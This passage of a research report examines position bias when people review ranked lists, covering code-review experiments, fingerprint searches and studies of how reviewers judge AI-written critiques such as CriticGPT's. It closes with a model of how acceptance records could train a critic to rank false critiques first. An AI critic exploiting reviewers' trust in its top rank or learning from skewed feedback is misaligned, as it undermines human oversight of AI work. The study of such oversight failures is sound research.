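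If the order carries no information, a reviewer who reads one valid and one false critique should reach the same estimate of how often the critic is right, whichever comes first. But in a ranked list, the critic's supposedly best critique comes first, so a mistake there is stronger evidence that the critic is unreliable than a mistake at the bottom. Someone who has used the critic for months already knows how often it is right, so either mistake should change their estimate much less.

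The bigger danger is that the reviewer stops testing their first impression. If the first critique is false, they may still read the others but check them only briefly against the code, and so miss the evidence that could restore their trust.

In the list from the beginning, a naming quibble comes first, an invented bug second and the real bug fourth. A reviewer who reads all five critiques may reach the fourth thinking that the code is sound and the critic is unreliable, and both impressions make them more likely to reject the real bug. If the real bug had come first, the reviewer might have thought the code was carelessly written and the critic was sharp, and accepted the invented bug too. We couldn't tell from a record of which critiques they accepted whether their opinion of the code or of the critic had influenced them.

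## How strongly do expert reviewers favour what is listed first?

Position has no detectable effect on expert reviewers in some cases and greatly reduces their accuracy in others. In the best experiment on code review, 61% of participants found a bug when its file came first, but only 36% did when it came last. For a second bug, the gap was much smaller and could have been chance. Fingerprint examiners, who work from computer-ranked lists, make more false matches near the top.

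Code review is a good place to start because tools such as GitHub and Gerrit list the files in a change alphabetically, which gives reviewers no reason to expect the worst problems at the top. If they still find more problems in the first file than in the last, trust in a ranker can't be the reason.

### Swapping two bugs

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, 72 of them software developers, to review a change to five short Java files. They had planted one bug in the first file and another in the last. They randomly gave each participant one of two versions, which differed only in which of the two buggy files came first. Participants didn't know about the bugs and reviewed the code as they normally would.

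One bug was in a function that set customers' discounts. The documentation specified 10% off for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code gave the discount only to those above level 2. The researchers call this a corner-case bug. The other was a missing "break" statement in a list of shipping costs by country. Without it, a Java program continues into the next item on the list, so the shipping cost for UK orders was multiplied by 1.27 and then doubled.

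| Bug | Found when its file was first | Found when its file was last | Difference | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 25 points | 0.011 |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 9 points | 0.346 |

Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the corner-case bug were 64% lower when its file came last rather than first. Odds are successes divided by failures, so they were 34/22 (about 1.55) when the file came first and 18/32 (about 0.56) when it came last. The chance of finding the bug fell by less, from 61% to 36%, a relative drop of 41%.

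Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position mattered for the corner-case bug but not for the missing break because the bugs take different kinds of mental effort to find. To find the corner-case bug, a reviewer has to read the documentation, work out what the code does and notice that the two disagree. A missing break is a familiar pattern that a reviewer can spot without understanding the rest of the code. One participant who found it said they always check for it because they had made the same mistake themselves. The bugs were about equally hard overall, with 52 people finding the corner-case bug and 50 finding the missing break.

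That is plausible, but the experiment is too small to show it. Allowing for chance, the true effect of being listed first could be an advantage of about 6 to 43 points for the corner-case bug, and anything from a 10-point disadvantage to a 28-point advantage for the missing break. These ranges overlap so much that position may have the same effect on both bugs.

Combining them gives a steadier estimate, since every participant had one bug in the first file and one in the last. Participants found 57% of the bugs in first files and 40% of those in last files. Thirty-four people found only the bug in the first file, and 16 found only the bug in the last. If position had no effect, a split that uneven would happen less than 2% of the time.

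The results also give no sign that reviewers stop once they find something good, as searchers do in the cascade model. If they did, finding the bug in the first file would make them less likely to find the one in the last. Of the 60 people who found the first bug, 26 (43%) also found the last, compared with 16 (35%) of the 46 who missed the first. Some early stopping could still be hidden, because careful reviewers tend to find both bugs.

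The reviewers seem to have put less work into the last file whether or not they had already found something. The researchers' software recorded that the first file was on screen for an average of 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09. Part of that gap may come from reviewers getting their bearings while the first file was open. The researchers suggest that attention fades during a review, or that the earlier files fill working memory, but they didn't test either explanation.

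After the review, the researchers showed participants both bugs and asked whether position might have affected their results. Most said no (72.6% for the corner-case bug and 76.4% for the missing break). Fregnan and colleagues see a mismatch between what developers believe influences them and what does. But because the sample is a group rather than one person, most of the denials may be correct.

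The 25-point gap means that the move changed the outcome for at least a quarter of people, and perhaps not many more. Up to three quarters could therefore have truthfully said that position made no difference to them, but no one could have known which group they were in.

The researchers recorded each participant's experience with professional development, Java and code review, and none of these clearly predicted who found either bug. But they didn't report whether position mattered less to the more experienced participants. The participants were volunteers, rewarded with a $5 donation to charity. Reviewers who will have to fix the product if a bug gets through may read the last file more carefully.

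### Comments on real changes

Fregnan and colleagues also studied reviewers' ordinary work, using 219,476 pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. In the 26,685 that had received a review comment from a person, files near the top of the list had more comments than files near the bottom.

Their statistical model estimates whether a file gets any comment and, if it does, how many. It adjusts for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether the file contains tests. The coefficients imply that the last file in the list has about 29% lower odds of getting any comment than the first. When the researchers counted only comments on the first version of each change, the reduction was about 20%.

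Alphabetical order isn't quite random, however. Test files tend to come late in it, for example, and reviewers comment less on tests. The model adjusts for that difference but not for every other way early and late files might differ. Reviewers also sometimes point out a problem once and expect the programmer to fix it everywhere, which would leave later files with fewer comments. One of the researchers checked 100 pull requests by hand and found such comments in eight, so this habit probably explains only a little of the pattern.

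In *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis on reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a commercial program for writing code made by JetBrains, where they work. Of 51,566 reviews, 9,475 had more than one file and at least one usable comment. In these, the correlation between a file's position and its share of the comments was −0.121, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. The correlation for the open-source projects was −0.203, so professionals working on a single product showed the same tendency, if anything more weakly.

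The JetBrains team also compared the alphabetical list with a shuffled one. They scored each review as 1 divided by the rank of the first file that had a comment, so a review scores 1 if that file was first in the list and 0.25 if it was fourth. The average was 0.537 for the real lists and 0.491 for the shuffled ones. The two averages should have been about the same if position had no influence and alphabetical order were unrelated to merit. The difference is statistically significant but small.

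Reviewers' comments were also related to the size of each file's changes. When the researchers re-sorted the files by number of changed lines, the average rose slightly, to 0.560. Change size, a simple sign of where problems might be, was therefore a little better than alphabetical order at putting a commented file near the top, even though the reviewers had worked from the alphabetical list. Larger changes also give reviewers more lines to comment on, so the comparison doesn't prove that they were finding the worst problems.

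### Do later files keep more bugs?

Comments are only a rough guide to how well people review code, because many are about style or ask for clarification. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) therefore looked for bugs that reviewers had missed. They analysed 330,343 pull requests with at least two files, from 182 projects in five programming languages.

For each file, they found the next pull request that changed it. If a commit to the file in that pull request had a word such as "bug", "fix" or "crash" in its description, they counted the earlier review as having missed a bug. By this measure, reviewers missed a bug in 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in position 30.

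A rise of 4.8 points over 30 places is small. Across all the files, the correlation between position and missed bugs was 0.022, so position accounts for about 0.05% of the variation. With 756,814 file records, even a difference this small is statistically significant.

The measure of missed bugs is also very loose. It flags 57% of the files in the analysis, and it's hard to believe that reviewers made mistakes in that many. When a programmer fixes a bug in a file, the bug may be much older than the previous pull request, or the previous reviewers may have had no way to see it. Rahman and colleagues checked that the keywords identify bug fixes well, but that doesn't show when each bug appeared.

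Pull request size also complicates the comparison between positions. Every pull request has a first file, but only very large ones have a thirtieth, and the bug rate varies with size. It was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with ten and above 59% for those with more than 20. The gap between small and medium-sized pull requests is about five times the gap between positions 1 and 30. To isolate the effect of position, we would need to compare early and late files within pull requests of the same size. Rahman and colleagues describe their result as an association and don't claim that file order causes bugs.

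Still, a large effect on reviewers can produce a small overall difference. Suppose one file in ten contains a bug that a reviewer could catch, and reviewers catch these bugs at the rates found in the experiment, 57% in first files and 40% in last files. They would then miss a bug in 4.3% of first files and 6% of last files. The catch rate falls by 17 percentage points, but the share of files with a missed bug rises by only 1.7 points, because most files have no bug to miss.

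After allowing for the size of the pull request, files with a later bug fix had 17% higher odds of having received a review comment than other files. Rahman and colleagues call this an "attention-effectiveness gap" and conclude that comments are a poor measure of how many bugs a review prevents. That conclusion is fair, but the result doesn't show that comments are useless. Complicated files attract more comments and contain more bugs, and they might have had even more bugs without the comments.

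Each extra file in a change lowered any particular file's odds of getting a reviewer comment by 8.7%. A file in a ten-file change therefore had about half the odds of one in a two-file change, whatever its position.

The paper misreports the earlier experiment as finding that people were 64% more likely to detect bugs in the first file. The 64% is the reduction in the odds of detecting a bug when its file came last, and it applies to only one of the two bugs.

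Rahman and colleagues report that in their earlier survey of 1,355 developers, 63.9% were concerned or unsure about whether the default file order might make them miss bugs, and only 10.2% thought alphabetical order was best. Many reviewers may already work around the default. According to the same paper, Bouraffa and colleagues found that 44.6% departed from alphabetical order, often to start with a large change. Each reviewer who does this weakens the link between a file's place on the list and when it gets read.

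### Fingerprints ranked by a computer

When investigators find a fingerprint at a crime scene, they can use a computer to search a database for similar prints. The computer lists the most likely match first, and an examiner decides whether any of the prints comes from the same finger. Reviewing an AI critic's list is more like this than like reading alphabetical files, because a machine ranks the items by estimated merit and an expert makes the final decision.

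Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, gave 23 fingerprint examiners altered lists as part of their normal casework. The 3,680 lists had 15 prints each, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. Some lists included the true match, which the researchers placed first, last or close to one end of the list.

The examiners were more likely to rule out the true match, or call the comparison inconclusive, when it was low on the list. They had considered these prints before giving a verdict, so failing to reach the bottom of the list doesn't fully explain the problem. They also made more false identifications near the top, sometimes when the true match was further down the same list.

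The evidence on missed matches is stronger than the evidence on false identifications, because the researchers chose where the true match went. If the other prints stayed in the computer's order, the one at the top would usually be the most similar wrong print, and examiners might mistake it for the true match wherever it was listed. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, describe the order of the lists as random, which would rule this out. But in their abstract, Dror and Wertheim mention moving only the true match.

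The computer also gave each print a similarity score, and the scores had no effect on the examiners. That is odd if they were relying on the computer's assessment, since a score, unlike a rank, can show how far the first print is ahead of the second. Perhaps they had learned from experience to expect a match at the top. Dror and Wertheim note that most successful searches put the match there. Examiners see this pattern in case after case, whereas learning what a particular score means takes more work.

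If so, the examiners' expectation was reasonable, but the experiment made it false. They also spent more time on the top print, according to Stewart and Kukucka. In the code review experiment, people found more bugs in the file they had open for longer. Here, extra time came with more identifications, including false ones, as if examiners kept looking until they saw the match they expected.

Relying on a good ranking can be sensible, as it is with search results, but a court treats the examiner's conclusion as independent evidence. If the computer's ranking influenced that conclusion, the court counts the ranking twice.

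Position may matter less for critiques because a reviewer can accept more than one. A crime-scene print comes from only one finger, so an examiner who wrongly matches it to the first print listed has a reason to reject the true match further down.

Some fingerprint experts take the problem seriously. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a plan under consideration to hide the scores and shuffle the list.

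### Three faces with confidence scores

Stewart and Kukucka found no such effect on identifications in a task with only three candidates. They asked 149 American adults, recruited online, to act as examiners using face-recognition software. Each participant saw a surveillance image of a robber and three similar-looking men, with the software's supposed confidence in each match. The scores were always 98 for the first face, 90 for the second and 84 for the third, but the faces appeared in random order. Participants rated how much each man looked like the robber, from 1 to 7, and then chose one or none.

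| Position and score | Average similarity rating | Share of identifications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% (38 people) |
| Second, 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% (35 people) |
| Third, 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% (37 people) |

The shares cover only the 110 people who picked someone. Another 37 said none of the men was the robber, and two gave no answer.

People rated the first face a full point higher for similarity than the third, but identified it about as often. Because the highest score always came first, we can't tell whether the score or the position raised the ratings. This matters less for identifications, where score and position together had no visible effect, though their effects may have cancelled out. With only 110 choices, the first face's true share could be between about 26% and 43%, so a moderate advantage is still possible.

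Many participants may not have been paying much attention. At the end, they had to say which of six statements about the faces were true, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes. The researchers had planned to exclude the rest but kept them because so few people would have been left. Inattention would tend to hide any effect of the scores.

The same people were quite easy to influence in a second task, which replaced the scores with random facts about each man's past. Of the 84 people who identified someone, 51.2% picked the man with convictions for similar crimes, 26.2% the man who had supposedly been in prison at the time and 22.6% the man who had served in the Coast Guard. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may sway people more than a number. The two tasks also used faces of different races, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the result raises the possibility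 that the wording of a critique affects reviewers more than its rank or confidence score.

As far as the researchers knew, none of the men was the robber, so every identification was a mistake. The experiment therefore can't show whether people overlook a true match in third place, the kind of error that position caused among the fingerprint examiners.

The participants weren't experts either, and it isn't clear whether experts would be more or less biased. Some research suggests professional face examiners are more cautious than novices about declaring a match, but professionals still make errors about 30% of the time in simulated searches. Stewart and Kukucka also cite a study in which misleading information had the same effect on experienced crime-scene investigators as on students, so expertise may make people more accurate without making them less suggestible.

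Real face searches can return dozens or hundreds of candidates. Stewart and Kukucka cite evidence that longer lists make people's identifications less accurate, and their reference list includes work on this by Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018). Position bias need not be the cause. Suppose an examiner has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each false candidate, wherever it appears in the list. The chance of at least one false match is about 6% with three candidates and 26% with 15. Similarly, a longer list from an AI critic gives reviewers more chances to accept an invented bug, so researchers measuring position bias should keep list length fixed.

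### Why the effects differ

The effect most likely varies so widely because some items take more work to judge than others. The clearest effect in code review was on a bug that people could find only by comparing the code with its documentation. Comparing fingerprints is also slow and difficult, while the participants in the face study could see all three candidates on one page. Stewart and Kukucka describe earlier forensic studies in which irrelevant information influenced examiners more when the evidence was hard to judge, and the same may be true of position.

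Making people judge every item separately, as the face study did, might also help. But the fingerprint examiners gave verdicts on prints low in the list and still got more of them wrong, so requiring a verdict on each item isn't enough.

Reviewers favoured early items even in alphabetical lists, so they can do this without trusting a ranker. A good ranking gives them a reason to expect more from the top items, so position could matter more for an AI critic's list than for a list of files. It could also matter less, because Fregnan and colleagues' participants had to find the bugs themselves, while a critique tells the reviewer where to look. The reviewer still has to check each critique. They can confirm a missing break in seconds, even if it is fifth on the list. To confirm the discount bug, they have to read the documentation and work out what happens to a customer at level 2, and they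 are more likely to skip that work at the end of a long review.

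## How do people treat critiques written by an AI?

Developers ignore many of the comments that AI tools leave on their code. But when people have to judge an AI's claims one at a time, they accept a lot of false ones. Neither finding comes from an experiment on order, and nobody appears to have published one in which reviewers saw the same AI critiques in different orders.

### The missing experiment

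*On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (Heumüller and Ortmeier, 2025) has the closest design. Heumüller and Ortmeier took 280 requests for code review from a public forum and showed four judges four comments on each, three from people and one from ChatGPT. The judges ranked the comments from best to worst and tended to put ChatGPT's first.

Heumüller and Ortmeier randomized the order of the comments only as a precaution, and they don't report whether comments did better when they appeared first. A test on their data might reveal a primacy effect. But because the judges had to rank all four comments, each no longer than 1,000 characters, it couldn't show whether reviewers stop reading before the end of a list.

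Other studies cover parts of the problem. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) corrects workers' ratings of AI answers for where each answer appeared, but these were whole answers to work tasks, not critiques. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) tests a ranked list of AI comments on 20 research papers. The top ten groups of comments covered 56% of the human reviewers' concerns that the AI had caught, compared with 28% for ten random groups. The ranking would therefore help an author who stops after ten groups, but the test doesn't show where authors stop.

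*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people chose the first option 38.2% of the time in one set of multiple-choice questions, probably because it was always the correct answer rather than because it came first. People who knew the answer would have chosen it in any position. In other sets, where the options were in random order, people chose the first one only 20.9% of the time, which is less than the 25% expected by chance.

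Without a direct experiment, it helps to know how well people can tell valid critiques from invalid ones. If the critic puts invented bugs at the top, even a reviewer who judges every critique correctly wastes time on them and may stop before reaching a real bug. A reviewer who judges badly may also accept the invented bugs as real.

### CriticGPT and the planted bugs

It is hard to measure how well reviewers judge critiques of ordinary code, because nobody has a complete list of its bugs. McAleese and colleagues got around this in 2024 by planting bugs to test CriticGPT, the OpenAI critic described earlier. Contractors added a subtle bug to code written by ChatGPT, then described it as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts.

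Contractors from the same pool, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed code without help. They took about 50 minutes per review but caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT. The researchers think this was mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the Python libraries.

In another test, reviewers checked code with bugs that contractors had previously caught in ordinary work. Some reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often left a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often edited one or added their own.

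| Who wrote the review | Coverage of serious bugs | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contractors alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractors with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The contractors seem to have helped mostly by deleting bad comments, though they left some in. McAleese and colleagues don't report how often contractors kept an invented bug, which would be the most useful figure here. They also didn't vary the order of the comments.

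Contractors working with CriticGPT got a better balance between bugs caught and false alarms than CriticGPT could reach alone at any setting. The researchers say they don't know which balance would help human reviewers most, because testing each one properly would be too expensive.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, a contractor rechecked the answer with the critique available. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

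This suggests that the critiques helped people find real faults, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, and the researchers don't describe any such selection for the 6%. Some contractors may also have believed a critique that was wrong. Still, in about three quarters of cases the contractors didn't accept that there was a serious problem.

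OpenAI has since put AI review into daily use. Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, and colleagues describe the newer system in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog. According to a summary of Trębacz's talk of the same name, the system checks every internal pull request and 80% of reactions to it are positive, but developers may come to rely on it too much. The software company ZenML reports that authors at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the system's comments.

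### Comments that nobody acts on

Earlier tools had much less influence. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 AI review tools that developers can add to GitHub projects. Four had left enough comments to compare with those people had made on the same projects during the same periods. The researchers used language models to judge whether later code changes dealt with each comment.

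| Source of comments | Comments | At least partly addressed | File never changed afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 2,831 | 4.2% | 84.2% |
| code-review-gpt | 773 | 0.9% | 97.4% |
| ai-pr-reviewer | 713 | 19.2% | 52.7% |
| ai-codereviewer | 169 | 6.5% | 48.5% |
| People | 1,166 | 60.0% | 8.2% |

Many AI comments gave developers little to act on. About 40% of those from ChatGPT-CodeReview contained no specific suggestion. The 0.9–19.2% and the 60% are shares of all comments, although the paper's discussion describes them as shares of specific, actionable ones. If we count only actionable comments, the figures rise to about 25% for the best AI tool and about 75% for people, so the gap remains large.

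These figures can't show whether developers ignored a comment or read it and decided it was wrong, because the code stays the same in both cases, but two comparisons offer some clues. Developers addressed more of ChatGPT-CodeReview's actionable comments when they had asked for the review themselves (12.8%) than when the tool ran automatically (6.8%). Across the four tools, developers who were new to a project addressed about 16% of actionable comments, while the most experienced addressed 3.3%. Experienced developers may be better at spotting wrong suggestions, or they may pay less attention to the tool.

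The model behind a tool also seems to affect how often developers act on its comments. Developers addressed 5.5% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's actionable comments when it ran on GPT-3.5 and 16.4% when it ran on GPT-4. Both models are now old, so developers probably address a larger share of comments from current critics.

One of the study's measures is loosely related to position. For each AI comment, the researchers recorded how much text other comments had already added to the pull request. In their model, AI comments that came after more text led to more changes. They should have led to fewer if developers lost interest as the discussion grew. This is only weak evidence against position bias, because pull requests with long discussions may get more attention overall.

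*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments by three coding agents on 341 Python projects. People or agents had marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

The figure of over 50% is for resolved comments, meaning that somebody closed the discussion on GitHub, which they can do without changing any code. Sun, Kuang and colleagues, who found under 20%, looked for changes in the code itself. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that uptake has risen.

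Most of the comments that stayed open got no answer. Of 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 (7%) had a reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of these discussions to find out why the comments were still open:

- In 114, the developer had accepted the comment but not closed the discussion.
- In 112, the developer explained that the code was that way on purpose.
- In 67, the developer said the comment was wrong.
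- The rest included disagreements, postponed work and questions that needed more discussion.

Developers don't accept everything an AI critic suggests, and researchers who review conference papers also seem hard to sway. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), people rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, but most reviewers said the AI reviews hadn't changed their evaluation. Their answer may be unreliable, since the shoppers in the product-review experiment often misjudged what had influenced them.

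### False claims that people accept

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested people's judgement more directly. An assertion is a line of code stating a condition that should be true, for example that a function's output is sorted. In the study, 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals, saw a series of short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. They had to decide whether each assertion was correct.

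| | Programmers accepted it | Programmers rejected it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct assertion | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| Incorrect assertion | 51.0% | 49.0% |

The programmers did no better than chance on the incorrect assertions. Their confidence was around 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 whether they were right or wrong. They spent less time when they wrongly accepted an assertion (97 seconds on average) than when they correctly rejected one (123 seconds). More experienced programmers were no more accurate.

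Some errors were much harder to see than others. One function was supposed to list the items that two lists had in common. The incorrect assertion looked reasonable but failed if an item appeared twice in the first list, and only 10% of programmers noticed.

These rates can show how poor judgement worsens the effects of a bad order. Suppose a list has five critiques, one describing a real bug and four describing invented ones, and a reviewer has time to check only two.

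| | Chance of accepting the real bug | Invented bugs accepted, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect judge, real bug in the top two | 100% | 0 |
| Perfect judge, real bug lower down | 0% | 0 |
| Judge like the programmers, real bug in the top two | 74% | 0.51 |
| Judge like the programmers, real bug lower down | 0% | 1.02 |

With the bad order, both reviewers miss the real bug, but the poor judge also accepts twice as many invented bugs. The exact numbers may not apply to critiques, because an assertion describes what code should do rather than claiming that something is wrong with it.

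Critics usually explain their critiques, but explanations may not help people judge them. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers who saw an explanation of the assertion were no more accurate overall than those who saw none. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required made people more confident (4.25 compared with 3.99) without making them more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked facts with an AI's help relied on it too much when its verdict came with reasoning or a confidence score, but less so when they saw two opposing arguments.

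Reviewers can also rely on an AI critic to decide where to look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and asked 29 developers to review the programs. The developers did some reviews alone and started others from a review written by ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's reviews raised 8.8 issues on average, and the developers kept 7.1 of them, or 81%. (The paper reports 89%, perhaps because it averages the percentages from separate reviews.) Keeping an issue wasn't necessarily a mistake, since many were true but trivial. The bigger problem was that the developers missed many of the planted faults. ChatGPT's reviews included 42% of these faults on average, and the developers' final reviews included a median of 50%, the same as when they worked alone.

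The developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews mostly stayed near the lines it had mentioned. They commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 when developers worked alone. In one program, ChatGPT missed a serious bug where the code used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. A reviewer who checks only the lines the critic mentions has little chance of finding a bug like that, however well the critic orders its list.

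### Do bad suggestions at the start put people off?

In the list at the start of this report, two weak critiques come before the real bug. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing whether a weak start makes people distrust what follows. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check ten figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them.

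Some participants first saw three correct figures, and the others first saw three wrong ones. Everyone then saw the same seven figures, four of which were wrong. The first three made no meaningful difference to how accurately people judged the other seven, or to how often they accepted wrong figures or rejected correct ones.

This is reassuring, and it conflicts with the earlier experiment, in which people who saw an AI's strengths first followed it too readily. But the early mistakes could lower participants' trust only if participants noticed them. Participants also had to answer on every screen, so they couldn't stop after a bad start, as a reviewer might. And the figures weren't ranked, so an early mistake gave participants no reason to expect the rest to be even worse.

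How hard an error was to check mattered much more. People caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of the errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for counting emissions.

People who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

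Beck and colleagues also tested whether extra work discourages people from correcting an AI. Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for other factors.

### When people ignore critiques and when they accept them

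Much of the difference between these studies may come from what happens if people do nothing. On GitHub, a developer who ignores an AI comment leaves the code as it was. In Tufano and colleagues' study, developers started with a review that already contained ChatGPT's comments, so an issue stayed in the review unless they removed it. In both cases, the easiest option was also the most common one. This also fits Beck and colleagues' finding that people made fewer corrections when rejecting a figure took more work.

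The quality of the suggestions also differed. Many of the GitHub comments were vague, so ignoring them was often sensible. Kaufman and Murali chose incorrect assertions that looked plausible, and half of the assertions each programmer saw were wrong. People may do better with a critic that is usually right, simply because they have fewer false claims to accept.

Reviewers at work also know their own projects, while people in an experiment are usually seeing the code for the first time. A developer can often dismiss a comment because they know the code is that way on purpose. This familiarity should make false critiques easier to reject, but it could also lead experienced developers to dismiss valid ones too quickly.

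The way a tool displays its suggestions can change how much attention they get. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a trial at Meta in which reviewers saw AI-written fixes next to the code. They felt responsible for checking the fixes, and reviews took longer. When the team hid the fixes behind a click, the slowdown disappeared.

These conditions could also determine what kind of mistake position bias causes. Suppose a reviewer checks the first two critiques on a list of five before running out of time. If critiques have no effect until somebody acts on them, a real bug in fourth place stays in the product. If the critic has already filled in the review, the unchecked critiques go to the programmer, who may fix the real bug but may also waste time on an invented one in fifth place.

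## What happens when the AI critic ranks its critiques wrongly?

When the ranking is wrong, reviewers accept fewer valid critiques and more invalid ones, even if they judge every critique they read equally well. If they also trust the ranking, the record of what they accepted can make an invalid critique look like the critic's best.

### Five critiques in three orders

In this hypothetical example, an AI critic lists five critiques, two of them valid. Reviewers examine the first critique 95% of the time, and the second through fifth 80%, 60%, 45% and 30% of the time. When they examine a critique, they accept it 80% of the time if it is valid and 20% of the time if it is invalid, regardless of its rank.

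We calculate the average number of valid critiques that reviewers accept by adding the examination chances at the valid critiques' ranks and multiplying by 0.8. If the two valid critiques are at the top, the average is (0.95 + 0.80) × 0.8 = 1.40.

| Order | Valid critiques accepted per list | Invalid critiques accepted per list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid ones at ranks 1 and 2 | 1.40 | 0.27 |
| Random order | 0.99 | 0.37 |
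| Valid ones at ranks 4 and 5 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Reviewers accept about 0.4 more valid critiques on average with a perfect ranking than with a random order, and about 0.4 fewer with the worst ranking. A reviewer who examined all five critiques would accept an average of 1.6 valid ones and 0.6 invalid ones, however they were ranked.

Reviewers may accept more than 20% of the invalid critiques they examine. If they accepted 51%, as programmers did with incorrect assertions, they would accept 1.2 invalid critiques per list in the worst order, twice the number of valid ones.

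A critic can rank a valid critique first and still do hardly any better than a random order. If the valid critiques are at ranks 1 and 5, reviewers accept 1.00 of them on average, compared with 0.99 when the order is random.

### When does ranking beat shuffling?

With fixed acceptance rates, ranking beats shuffling only if validity and examination go together, meaning that the valid critiques tend to be where reviewers look. The size of the gain is:

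extra valid acceptances = a × n × cov(v, θ)

Here a is the share of examined valid critiques that reviewers accept, and n is the number of critiques. For each rank, v is the chance that the critique there is valid and θ is the chance that reviewers examine it. The covariance, cov(v, θ), is positive if reviewers tend to be more likely to examine the ranks where critiques are more likely to be valid.

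In the example, reviewers examine a critique with an average probability of 0.62. The probabilities for the top two ranks are 0.33 and 0.18 higher, a total of 0.51. Multiplying this total by 0.8 gives the gain of 0.41. Invalid acceptances fall by 0.2 × 0.51, or about 0.10, because every valid critique that moves up pushes an invalid one down.

The covariance is zero if reviewers read everything or if the critic's scores are unrelated to validity. It can also be zero for a very good ranking if reviewers don't follow it. For example, a reviewer who reads comments in file order gains nothing from a summary table sorted by severity.

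Search researchers have a similar rule, the probability ranking principle, under which the best order puts the documents most likely to be relevant first. Penha and Hauff (2021), in *On the Calibration and Uncertainty of Neural Learning to Rank Models*, trace it to Robertson in 1977. They also cite two conditions that Gordon and Lenk added in 1991, that the probabilities must be well calibrated and that they must be certain. Penha and Hauff tested rankers built on BERT, an early language model, and found that they were not reliably calibrated on unfamiliar data.

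*Click Efficiency* (2011) shows that the principle can also fail when readers may abandon the list partway, even if they judge each item's relevance correctly. Suppose one critique has a 60% chance of being valid but is so badly written that 40% of reviewers close the list after reading it. Another has a 50% chance of being valid and makes nobody leave. With the 60% critique first, reviewers read 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 valid critiques on average. With the 50% critique first, they read 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. So the critic should sometimes rank the critique most likely to be valid below a less likely one.

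### How acceptance records can mislead

Now suppose reviewers trust the critic's first choice, so when they examine an invalid critique at rank 1, they accept it 40% of the time instead of 20%. The critic uses the worst order, and everything else in the example stays the same.

| Rank | Critique | Accepted once examined | Accepted out of all showings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Invalid | 40% | 38% |
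| 2 | Invalid | 20% | 16% |
| 3 | Invalid | 20% | 12% |
| 4 | Valid | 80% | 36% |
| 5 | Valid | 80% | 24% |

The invalid critique at the top has the highest acceptance rate on the list. Reviewers now accept more invalid critiques (0.66 per list) than valid ones (0.60). A company that looked only at the last column would conclude that the critic had ranked its best critique first. If the company then trained the critic on those records, the critic would learn to rank critiques like that one at the top.

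If the company knew how often reviewers examined each rank, it could divide the last column by those rates to recover the column before it. The valid critiques would then come out ahead, but the false one at rank 1 would still score twice as high as the other two invalid ones. It could even beat a valid critique that is hard to confirm. If reviewers accepted a critique of a subtle but real bug only 35% of the time after examining it, that critique would score lower than the false one, which would score 40%.

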